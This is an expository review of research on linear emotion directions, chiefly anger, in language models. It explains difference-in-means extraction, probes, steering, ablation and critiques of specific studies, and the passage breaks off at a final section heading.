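# Linear representations of anger and other emotions in language models

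## Emotion directions and how they are measured

As a large language model processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to emotion concepts. One pattern tends to be strong when the passage involves anger, and others when it involves fear or gratitude. Researchers treat each pattern as a direction in the space of these numbers and call it an emotion direction, or emotion vector. They extract the anger direction from text in which someone is angry. They can then measure how strongly it is present when the model processes a passage, or add or remove it while the model runs to see how the output changes.

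Much recent work on emotion directions builds on *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which found such directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used them to change the model's behaviour. For anger, this raises the question of whether a user's insults measurably change these representations. Another question is whether anger is causally distinct from two similar kinds of direction: hostile-persona directions, which make a model speak and act as a malicious character when strengthened, and toxicity directions, which promote abusive or obscene text.

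Neither question concerns felt experience. An internal marker of fury would help a network predict what a furious customer will write next, whether or not the network feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply subjective experience, and the same is true of every measurement described below.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes a new vector from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the vector already there. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts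 the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token.

Researchers take most of the measurements in the residual stream, because earlier layers use it to pass results to later ones. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, gives evidence that models write features into small subspaces of the stream and that later layers read them out. An activation is the stream's vector at one layer and one token position. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers, and each activation has 4,608 numbers.

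Any reading therefore comes from a particular model, layer and token. Researchers also need to say whether the model is a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or a post-trained model, which has been trained further to act as an assistant. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) chose the base version of Gemma 2 27B so that assistant training could not have produced the directions he found.

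### What a linear direction is

Work on emotion directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In the version given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), an activation h is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. If anger is one of these concepts, its vector gets longer as anger increases, but its direction stays the same, whether the passage is about a parking ticket or a divorce.

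In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some features linearly. Counterexamples already count against the strong version. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any feature that fails a test as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset.

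A linear readout can fail because it targets the wrong feature, even when the model stores the relevant information linearly. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts trained to tell black stones from white ones were 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers redefined the feature as "my stone" versus "your stone". Similarly, a failed search for "the user is angry" might only mean that the model stores a slightly different feature.

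### Difference in means: a worked example

The most common way to find a direction is also the simplest. As *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes it, the direction is the difference between the model's average activation on texts that express a concept and its average on texts that do not.

1. Run a set of angry texts through the model and average the activations. The result is (3, 1).
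2. Do the same with neutral texts. The result is (1, 1).
3. Subtract the second from the first. The anger direction is (2, 0).

The direction's second entry is 0 because both averages have the same second entry. Suppose a new text has activation (2.5, 4). Its projection measures how far it lies along the direction. To calculate it, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add the products, and divide by the direction's length, which gives (2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 2 = 2.5. The 4 doesn't affect the result because it is multiplied by 0. Neutral texts have an average projection of 1 and angry texts 3, so the new text is three quarters of the way from the neutral average to the angry one.

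Steering uses the same direction to change the activation. Adding half the direction gives (2.5, 4) + (1, 0) = (3.5, 4), and the model continues from there as though the text had been angrier. Subtracting half gives (1.5, 4). The steering strength is the length of the added vector, which researchers often express as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. Here the activation has a length of about 4.7, so adding a vector of length 1 is a strength of roughly 0.21. Real experiments usually use smaller strengths. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) used strengths of 0.01 to 0.05 on two small Qwen models.

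The full-size method differs from the toy example mainly in scale. Hollowell ran 205,200 short stories, written to depict 171 emotions, through Gemma. He averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. The "anger vectors" in two papers can represent different things because they depend on the baseline subtracted. Subtracting the mean over all emotions leaves only what separates anger from joy, grief and the rest, while subtracting neutral text, as in the toy example, also leaves whatever separates emotional writing from flat writing.

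### Putting the reading on a scale

A raw projection of 2.5 is hard to interpret without knowing which values are typical. A z-score measures how many standard deviations the projection is from the average over a large body of ordinary text. If ordinary texts average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a projection of 2.5 has a z-score of 3, which is unusual. The score depends on which ordinary texts are used, so a message may look extreme compared with encyclopedia articles but unremarkable compared with customer complaints.

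Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The toy anger direction (2, 0) has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with (2, 2). Researchers use the measure to compare an activation with a direction, or one direction with another. Comparing two directions is the natural first check on whether the anger and hostility directions are the same.

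Cosine similarity also needs a baseline, because activations in many models lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have similar activations. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, ran 20 emotionally neutral factual sentences through several small models and found average similarities of 0.69 in one Llama model and 0.988 in a Gemma 3 model. In SmolLM2, another small model, the happy and sad directions had a cosine similarity of 0.32, which looks more like real separation than mild similarity when compared with that model's baseline of 0.81.

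The similarity between emotion directions also depends on the layer. In the same SmolLM2, Jeong measured the average similarity between different emotion directions at four of the 24 layers and found 0.96 at layer 6, 0.36 at layer 12, 0.41 at layer 18 and 0.93 at the last layer. A researcher who measured only layer 6 and the last layer would have concluded that the model barely distinguishes one emotion from another.

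### Trained probes

A probe is a simple linear readout that detects a concept from activations. Projecting activations onto a difference in means is one common kind. The other is a trained logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the text is angry. The learned weights also form a direction, which can differ from the difference in means.

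A trained probe can separate texts that overlap along the difference in means. In the toy example, suppose the angry average of (3, 1) came from two texts at (2, 0) and (4, 2), and the neutral average of (1, 1) from two texts at (0, 0) and (2, 2). Along the difference in means, the angry texts score 2 and 4 and the neutral texts score 0 and 2, so one angry text ties with one neutral text. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first separates them perfectly, giving both angry texts 2 and both neutral texts 0. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes this situation in real activations, where two classes overlap heavily along the line between their means but a trained classifier separates them fairly well.

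Researchers usually score a readout by its AUC (also called AUROC), the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. This is the probability that a randomly chosen angry text gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen comparison text, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect readout scores 1. In the toy case, the difference in means gives the angry text a higher reading in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the fourth, so its AUC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. The trained probe has an AUC of 1.

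A trained probe is flexible and will use anything that predicts the label, including accidental patterns in the dataset. Researchers cannot tell from a high score what the probe used.

### Cleaning a direction

The difference in means can also pick up unrelated differences between the texts. Suppose the angry texts were longer than the neutral ones, and length shifted the second number so that the angry average was (3, 2). The direction would then be (2, 1), which mixes anger with length. Researchers usually remove the unwanted part by running neutral text through the model, using principal component analysis to find the directions along which those activations vary most, and projecting these out of the emotion direction. If the neutral activations vary mainly in the second number, this turns (2, 1) back into (2, 0).

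Cleaning can have a large effect. Khan and colleagues measured how well each of eight emotion directions picked out its own emotion. In the smaller Qwen model, cleaning raised the mean AUC over all layers from 0.616 to 0.883. At the layer they used for later tests, a single component accounted for 99.74% of the variance in neutral text and had been masking everything else. The same procedure had a smaller effect in Gemma, where it removed 18% of the variance in Hollowell's vectors.

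Cleaning of this kind removes only what varies in neutral text. Polite exchanges about geography or code contain almost no swearing, so whatever swearing contributes to an anger direction probably remains after cleaning. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this problem more generally in terms of superposition, in which models pack many features into overlapping subspaces. A direction computed from a finite set of contrasting texts may therefore also carry other factors that occur alongside the target. Because angry people insult and swear, an anger direction built from realistic angry text may contain some hostility and obscenity from the start.

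### Features without labels, and reading a direction as words

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without contrasting texts. It is a small, separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers name these directions, called features, by reading passages in which each one is active. The best-known example, included in Lee and colleagues' survey, is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it made the model write more about the bridge. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what counts as an angry text, but a feature's name is still their judgement, based on a sample of passages.

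The single most active token is a poor guide to what an emotion direction represents. In Hollowell's check on text outside the training stories, at least 52% of the emotion directions had their highest readings on tokens with no conceptual content. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the reading peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. The passages around the peak tokens usually did fit the emotion.

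Researchers can also apply the model's last step, which converts a vector into token scores, directly to a direction. The scores show which tokens the direction promotes and suppresses. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the anger direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 most strongly promotes "anger", "angry", "rage" and "fury", followed by an obscenity, which is a slight hint that anger and toxicity may be hard to separate. This method measures only the direction's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. In Gemma, the token lists became interpretable only around layers 22 to 26.

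### Present, sufficient, needed

Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful probe is evidence that a model has formed a representation, because it shows that a linear readout can recover the information. The model may not use that information, so researchers have to intervene on the representation to find out whether it does.

Steering is an intervention that adds an emotion direction to the model's activations. If adding the anger direction makes the output angrier, the direction is sufficient to change the output in that setting. This does not show that the model relies on the direction without steering, because adding a large enough amount of any direction will change something. Khan and colleagues compared their steering with fifty random directions of the same size. Their uncleaned valence direction, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotion,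 changed the model's sentiment judgements less than the most effective random direction did, while the cleaned version changed them more. Steering can also make the output incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy kept the output fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity.

Only removing a direction tests whether the model depends on it. Ablation deletes an activation's component along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged, so (2.5, 4) in the toy example becomes (0, 4). Neutral texts in that example have a component of 1, so ablation gives the activation a value that neutral texts don't have. A drop in performance might therefore come from losing the anger representation or from the unusual activation value.

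Ablation needs a matched control, a comparison that differs from the test only in the property under study. Khan and colleagues found that a probe trained on only the eight emotion readings could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model. Deleting the whole space spanned by the emotion directions lowered the model's own accuracy on such tweets by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 0.78 points for random spaces with the same number of dimensions. But the emotion deletion also disturbed the activations about six times as much. When the researchers scaled the two disturbances to the same size, deleting the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than deleting a random space, and by 1.10 points more in the larger model. On sentences from film reviews, no extra loss remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

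So the readout was near 90%, but the measurable dependence was fairly small. Even that dependence is ambiguous, because between 41 and 67% of the models' sentiment direction, measured by squared length, lay inside the emotion space, so removing "emotion" also removed a good deal of plain positive-versus-negative sentiment. A null result would be ambiguous too, since the model may hold the same information somewhere the ablation missed.

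The same difficulty applies to anger, hostility and toxicity. A low cosine similarity between two directions is weak evidence that they are separate, since later layers could still turn both into the same behaviour. Better evidence would be a dissociation, where one representation or behaviour changes and the other does not, such as a model that still writes angrily after researchers remove its toxicity direction. Tests with insults need matched messages, because an abusive message differs from a polite one in vocabulary, length and often topic, and an anger direction will activate on angry words whoever their target is. A fair test compares the insult with an equally crude message aimed elsewhere. It should also measure the direction at the reply position, the last token before the model's answer, where the answer's planned tone is easier to tell apart from the user's.

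## Probing studies: finding anger in model activations

Two early studies of emotion in language models, both from 2023, preceded the work on Claude. Tigges and colleagues studied sentiment, the broad difference between positive and negative text. They found that models represent it linearly and that context, such as a negation, changes the measured sentiment. Zou and colleagues briefly examined emotions as part of a wider study of linear directions, an approach called representation engineering. Sofroniew and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, report that Zou and colleagues found directions for several emotions and showed that adding them could change how often a model refused requests.

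Sentiment is too coarse for studying anger, because anger, grief and fear are all negative. To isolate anger, researchers have to compare it with many other emotions, including other unpleasant ones.

### Extracting the directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues started from a list of 171 emotion words, many of them related to anger. The list includes "angry", "mad", "furious", "enraged", "irate" and "outraged", milder words such as "annoyed", and close relatives such as "hostile", "hateful" and "vengeful". They made a direction for each word in three steps.

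1. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories about a character who feels the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The topics are everyday events, such as a chef getting a harsh review or a neighbour's dog escaping into the yard. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and setting.
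2. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, averaged again over the emotion's 1,200 stories, and subtracted the mean across all the emotions, the same procedure that Hollowell used on Gemma.
3. They cleaned the direction by removing the principal components that explained 50% of the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues, in which a person asks an AI for help with things like code or factual questions.

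Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so the subtraction also removes most of what the topics contribute. For example, a story about a harsh review mentions food whether the chef is furious or amused. Cleaning mattered less here than in the small Qwen models described earlier. It reduced some of the fluctuation from token to token, but the main findings also held for the uncleaned directions.

The weak point of this method is that Sonnet 4.5 wrote the same stories on which the researchers measured its activations. The advantage is that the stories match whatever the model associates with the word "angry". But if the model has stock ways of writing an angry character, such as clenched jaws and slammed doors, the anger direction will contain those too. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they conveyed the intended emotion. This would catch mislabelled stories,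 but not a tendency to portray an emotion in the same few ways. The researchers acknowledge that some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

### Checks on new text

To test whether directions made from stories also work on other text, Sofroniew and colleagues computed readings on a large collection of documents and chat logs. The passages with the highest readings for an emotion illustrated that emotion. They also wrote 12 user messages, each describing a situation that suggests one emotion without naming it. In the message for anger, a coworker has taken credit for the user's work for months and has just won a promotion for it. They measured every direction at the reply position, the colon after "Assistant", and the readings generally matched the intended emotions.

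This test provides limited evidence about anger for two reasons. First, it includes only one anger message, which ends with the user wanting to scream, so the wording itself strongly hints at the emotion. Second, all 12 messages increased activation along the "loving" direction, which the researchers think happened because the model was preparing a sympathetic answer. If so, a measurement at the reply position reflects both the user's situation and the tone of the coming reply.

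In a stricter test, the researchers varied only the dose in the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from safe to dangerous, and found that the emotion readings changed with it. They looked more closely at a similar message in which the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, early layers show no systematic difference between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" direction is stronger for the 8,000 mg version, most of all at the reply position. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the difference can't come from emotional vocabulary. This is the best evidence in the study that the directions respond to meaning, though it concerns fear rather than anger.

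Another check is to look at which words a direction promotes. The anger direction promotes words for anger, although the prompt had banned them from the stories, so the model connects the described behaviour with the name of the emotion. The direction also promotes an obscenity, which is harder to interpret. None of the other 11 directions in the published table has it among its top five promoted tokens, and the "happy" and "calm" directions have it among their five most suppressed. Swearing therefore seems to go with anger in particular rather than with unpleasant emotions in general, at least in this small sample.

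The anger direction can also be active when nobody in the conversation sounds angry. In one test transcript, a user asked for game features to "maximize engagement" among young, lower-income players who already spent heavily on chance-based mechanics. The anger reading stayed high while the model reasoned about how the features would exploit these players, and fell when the model refused. This example came from the top-ranked transcripts in a pool of more than 6,000, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

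A probe can also do well on held-out data without measuring what it was meant to measure. The same researchers wanted to know whether the model keeps a character's emotion active when the character is hiding it or talking about something else. They generated such dialogues and trained a logistic regression to tell 15 emotions apart. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues was between 39 and 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the readings were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues doesn't rule this out, because they came from the same generator.

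### Valence, arousal and the anger cluster

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the 171 emotion directions to see how they are arranged. The first axis accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, so it looks like valence. The second accounts for 15% and looks like arousal, or intensity, with serene and reflective emotions at one end and angry and playful ones at the other.

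An earlier study collected human ratings of pleasantness and arousal for 45 of the same emotions. Positions on the first axis correlate with the pleasantness ratings at r = 0.81, and positions on the second correlate with the arousal ratings at r = 0.66. The arrangement is fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones, although arousal is sometimes split between the second and third axes.

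These two axes do not single out anger, because terror is also unpleasant and intense. Whatever separates the two emotions lies mostly in the remaining 59% of the variance. Sorting the directions into ten clusters puts anger, hostility and frustration together. This does not show that anger and hostility are the same direction, since each cluster holds about 17 of the 171 words on average. The direction for "hostile" comes from stories about characters who feel hostile, and is different from a hostile-persona direction, which makes the model itself act maliciously.

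The researchers treat the geometry as only a sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors without generating anything, might produce a similar map from the stories or even from the emotion words alone. A direction could have the right position on the map because the model has learned which words go together.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that opposites such as joy and sadness have negative cosine similarity. Some pairs must have negative similarity whatever the model has learned, because each of the 171 directions is a difference from a common mean, so the directions add up to zero. If all the directions were the same length, the average similarity over all pairs would be exactly −1/170. The result is still informative because the negative pairs are the ones people would call opposites.

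### What open models add

Anyone can examine the activations of an open model, so studies of these models cover more kinds of text. Several use text written by people, which researchers did not use to find the Claude directions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain what separates anger from other unpleasant emotions. It draws on appraisal theory, the psychological theory that emotions depend on how people judge a situation. Its dataset, crowd-enVENT, has 6,800 descriptions of real events. The people who wrote them labelled each event with one of 13 options and rated it on scales such as how pleasant it was and who was responsible. People who reported anger typically rated the event as unpleasant and someone else as responsible. Guilt is also unpleasant, but people who feel it see themselves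 as responsible.

Tak and colleagues trained linear probes on ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The probes improved up to the middle layers and then levelled off, at about layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. In that model, the researchers also trained probes for the appraisals and compared their directions with the emotion directions. The similarities fitted appraisal theory, but they were largest in the early layers, where the appraisal probes did not work, and close to zero by the last layer. The match with the theory is therefore suggestive, and the pattern in the human ratings is probably the more reliable result.

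The probes were also tested on easy examples, because the researchers kept only the descriptions where the model chose the same emotion as the writer, at least 2,700 for each model. They had good reason to do this, since emotion labels are subjective and human readers match the writer only about half the time. The researchers took the activations at the last token of a prompt that asked for the emotion, so a probe there might just detect the word the model was about to produce.

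*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* applies a similar filter to harder material. The dataset is GoEmotions, about 58,000 Reddit comments that human raters labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Gemma 2 9B chose the right label only about 19% of the time and Mistral 7B about 14%. The researchers kept only the comments that each model labelled correctly and trained a separate probe for each pair of emotions. Average accuracy was above 90% at every layer in Gemma and ranged from about 55 to 89% in Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. These results cover only a minority of the comments, probably the clearest examples of each emotion.

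They then used the probes' accuracies as distances to make a map, with two emotions far apart if a probe could easily separate them. Anger was near sadness and disgust. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. It was also slightly curved, in a V shape with neutral at the bottom, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. A straight direction is still a good local approximation, which is enough for most probing studies.

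Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether the same directions work across languages and styles. They found an emotional subspace in versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, using neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. They tested it on eight human-written datasets in English and five other languages, including tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries. The average activation for an emotion in the human texts had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.94 with its counterpart in the rewritten sentences. Probes in this subspace identified the emotion of human-written text with an average accuracy of 39 to 47%, and were not consistently more accurate in English.

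The accuracies are more informative than the similarities, which are hard to judge without a baseline for unrelated texts. The accuracies are above chance but far below the near-perfect scores that probes reach on purpose-written examples. An emotion's average position can be stable across languages even if individual sentences expressing different emotions overlap heavily. That overlap is a problem for studying user messages, which requires identifying the emotion in individual sentences.

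### How extraction choices change the result

Jeong compared two ways of finding emotion directions in small models. One records activations while the model writes a story about an emotion, and the other records them while it reads a prepared passage. Writing gave better-separated directions in all seven comparisons, with an average similarity between emotions of 0.36 to 0.63, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 for reading. However, Jeong used ten stories per emotion but only three passages, and took activations from the middle of the stories but from the end of the passages. Either difference could account for part of the gap.

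Jeong also found that no pair of opposite emotions had a negative similarity in any of the models. The lowest value was 0.18, for "loving" and "hostile" in Mistral 7B. Jeong concludes that the method used on Claude does not transfer directly to small models. However, Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions, and this difference alone can change the sign of the similarity.

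Suppose that the first number in an activation measures how emotional the writing is and the second measures valence. Relative to neutral text, anger is at (3, −1) and joy is at (3, 1). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, because both are emotional. If we subtract their mean, (3, 0), anger becomes (0, −1) and joy becomes (0, 1), and the similarity is −1. The similarity changed even though the model didn't, so Jeong's positive values might reflect the choice of baseline more than the size of the models.

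*Gemotions*, a replication posted on Hugging Face that has not been peer reviewed, followed the original method more closely. It used the same 171 emotions and the same subtraction on Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model from Google, compressed to fit on one consumer graphics card. A different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, generated the 171,000 stories, so the results do not depend on Gemma processing text it had generated itself. Valence was again the main axis, explaining 32 to 39% of the variance at each of the 11 layers tested.

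The second axis matched arousal imperfectly, with "stubborn", "vindictive" and "spiteful" at one end and "serene", "peaceful" and "nostalgic" at the other. The degree of hostility is therefore one of the main ways emotions differ in this model. Clustering put "angry", "furious", "hostile" and "disgusted" in one group of 21 words, and "vengeful", "vindictive" and "spiteful" in a separate group with "defiant" and "stubborn". This split between being angry at someone and being set against them is sensible, though another clustering method might divide the words differently.

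The replication's check on outside text is less convincing. It projected 5,000 samples from the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents, and 5,000 chat logs onto the directions. Both gave nearly the same ranking of emotions, with "reflective", "lonely" and "desperate" at the top. The project presents this as validation, but it is hard to see why documents and chatbot conversations should express loneliness equally. More likely, ordinary text differs from the stories in some constant way, which shifts the readings for each emotion by a fixed amount. Z-scores are meant to correct this shift, which makes raw readings of "angry" and "lonely" on the same message not comparable.

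### Emotion words or emotional meaning

The main objection to these studies is that the probes might only detect emotion words. People who write about being angry often say so, and a probe that only detected words like "furious" would score well on most datasets. The probes might instead detect vivid writing, since emotional passages tend to have more detail than neutral ones.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested both possibilities. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes that convey eight emotions through situations and behaviour, with no emotion words or descriptions of inner states. In one rage vignette, papers lie scattered across a conference table after a falsified report is discovered. Another 96 vignettes covered the same topics without the emotion. Keeman then trained probes on base and assistant versions of three models.

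The probe distinguished emotional vignettes from neutral ones with an AUC of at least 0.999 in all six models, and the AUC reached its ceiling within the first 38% of the layers. To check that the probe was not just detecting vivid writing, Keeman gave it 24 neutral passages with as much sensory detail as the emotional ones. It classified none of them as emotional, and the average probability it gave for "emotional" was 0.04.

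Telling the eight emotions apart was harder. The table compares probes on the vignettes with probes on 80 descriptions from crowd-enVENT, which Keeman calls rich in emotion words. The last two columns give the results for probes trained on one set and tested on the other.

| Model | AUC, texts with emotion words | AUC, vignettes | Trained on word-rich texts, tested on vignettes | Trained on vignettes, tested on word-rich texts |
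|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |
| Gemma 2 9B, assistant | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |

The probes trained on the word-rich texts scored between 0.81 and 0.94 AUC on the vignettes, where random guessing would score about 0.5, so they had learned more than emotion words. (Keeman gives the chance level as 12.5%, but that is for accuracy with eight categories.) They scored lower than probes tested on the kind of text they were trained on, with the largest drop in the smallest model, which suggests that they relied partly on something specific to the word-rich texts. The base models did at least as well as the assistants on the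 vignettes, so this ability comes from pretraining.

Keeman attributes the drop to the removal of emotion words, but the two sets differ in other ways. Members of the public wrote one and a psychologist wrote the other, and in four of the six models the activations grouped more strongly by set than by emotion. The word-rich set might also contain fewer emotion words than its description implies. Tak and colleagues, who used the same corpus, give as examples "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" for pride and "A housemate came at me with a knife" for fear, neither of which names an emotion. This weakens the comparison between Keeman's two sets, but also means that earlier probing results on this corpus depended less on emotion words than Keeman's criticism implies.

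Keeman goes further and argues that models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects emotional content and one that identifies the specific emotion. Part of the evidence comes from copying activations from a model's processing of one text into its processing of another. When the two texts came from different sets and had different emotions, the copying succeeded every time. Keeman interprets this as the transfer of a general signal of emotional importance. But Keeman defines success as the model's answer moving towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, a 100% success rate would mean that the specific emotion had transferred, which is the opposite conclusion. The claim about two mechanisms needs clearer evidence.

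Like Tak and colleagues, Keeman took activations just before the model named the emotion, so a probe could have detected the planned answer "rage" even if the vignette contained no such word. That would still show that the model can infer rage from a situation, but not that it represents anger when nobody has asked about it. The Claude experiments partly address this, because the user in the dose example asks for more medicine, not for the name of an emotion.

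Sofroniew and colleagues also tested negation, which separates a word from its meaning more directly. They compared statements that someone is feeling an emotion with statements that they are not. At the emotion word, early layers gave similar readings for both, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version had fallen to nearly zero while the other stayed high. The late layers therefore reflect the meaning of the statement, but a study that measured only the early layers, which respond to the word, would find the keyword detector that critics suspect.

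A direction could still pass the coworker test, and probably Keeman's conference-table vignette, by responding to unfair treatment at work rather than to anger in general. Keeman tried to rule this out by checking whether vignettes about the same emotion resembled each other across different topics. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they had little power with only four vignettes per topic. Keeman estimates that about three times as many vignettes would be needed. Until someone runs that larger test, the broad range of topics in the Claude stories is the better safeguard against mistaking a topic for an emotion.

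### How reliably probes read anger

The main scores in these studies are averages over several emotions, so they don't directly show how well probes detect anger. Indirect evidence suggests that anger is about as easy to detect as other strong negative emotions. Keeman reports that rage, grief and terror tended most strongly to cluster across topics, although this result comes from the same underpowered tests.

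For a rough comparison of emotions, Reichman and colleagues counted the individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguished a given emotion from the others with an AUC above 0.9. Across six basic emotions, an average of 75% of neurons per layer met this threshold, with 98% for sadness, 97% for surprise and 48% for fear. The other three emotions, anger, disgust and happiness, must therefore average about 69%, which would put anger in the middle if it is typical of the three. These percentages are so high that the neurons may also have been responding to simpler features of the text, such as punctuation or phrasing.

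Anger is much harder to separate from its neighbours. In *Gemotions*, the directions for "angry" and "mad" have a cosine similarity of 0.957, and those for "enraged" and "furious" 0.966. We would expect synonyms to be this similar, but it means the many anger words on the list give few independent measurements. Anger also overlaps with disgust in earlier work by Zhang and Zhong, which Sofroniew and colleagues cite, and "disgusted" is in the anger cluster in Gemma 4.

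A high reading on the anger direction is therefore good evidence that a passage involves anger or something close to it, rather than joy, calm or neutral text. It is weaker evidence that the passage involves anger rather than hostility or disgust. An insult usually expresses all three, so the "angry" reading alone doesn't show which of them the model represented.

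## Whose emotion the directions track

When a user insults a model, a high anger reading could mean that the model represents the user as angry, or that it is preparing an angry reply. Sofroniew and colleagues ran several experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to distinguish between these possibilities.

### The user's message and the reply position

The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one we would expect in the reply. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. In another, the user complains that the model's last response wasted their time. Each message ends with "What do you think?". The researchers took readings at the full stop before that question and at the reply position, the colon after "Assistant".

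The readings at the two positions were weakly correlated (r = 0.11). The "loving" direction was stronger at the reply position for all eight messages. Other emotions carried over only when they suited the reply. Excitement could carry over, but the readings shifted towards calm when the user criticised the model or was afraid of it.

The researchers then generated the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. Readings at the reply position predicted these averages well (r = 0.87, about 76% of the variance), and readings at the full stop did so less well (r = 0.59, about 35%).

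The test used only eight messages, and only one of them was hostile towards the model. The colon is also right next to the reply, while the full stop is several tokens further back, so closeness alone may explain some of the gap. The figure of 0.11 is hard to reconcile with the other two. If all three described the same readings, 0.59 would be about the highest value possible, and the reply's readings would have to be an almost exact weighted sum of the readings at the full stop and the colon. The researchers probably calculated the 0.11 on a different set of readings, so it is safer to treat it as showing a weak correlation than as a precise value.

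A longer transcript shows the same separation for a single emotion. A user writes a frantic, overexcited message, and the model answers warmly but in a more measured tone. The "happy" direction is active on both turns, while the "calm" direction is inactive on the user's message and active on the reply and the colon before it.

Readings on the user's turn don't always describe the user. In the painkiller example from the probing studies, the researchers interpret the high "terrified" reading on the user's cheerful message as the model's assessment of the situation. A high anger reading on an insult could likewise reflect both how the model evaluates the user's behaviour and how angry the user is.

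### Locality

The researchers describe the emotion directions as local. A reading reflects the emotion most relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write, and it doesn't stay high just because a character still feels that emotion.

They tested this with a message from a user who has been married for ten years and says that things have lately been either "really good" or "really hard". The rest of the message, about a big anniversary party, is identical in both versions. In early layers, the readings differ at the word "good" or "hard" but hardly at all during the description of the party. In late layers, a smaller difference persists through the description, and the "happy" readings differ greatly at the reply position. The model carries the state of the marriage forward, most clearly where that information is needed to write an answer.

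Another test used 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both again. If that sentence refers to a calm friend as "her", for example, the "calm" reading at that word is low in early layers and rises in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low. The model seems to look up the emotion of whoever the text is about at that moment.

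High readings on the Assistant's turn may have little to do with the Assistant. When a user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that develops its own goals, the "guilty" direction was active throughout the answer. In transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, most of the highest readings came from passages where the task called for emotional writing, such as role-play, or where the model was reading emotional material. An angry villain in a story could raise the anger reading in the same way, so anyone studying insults also has to check what the model is writing about.

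### Present speaker and other speaker

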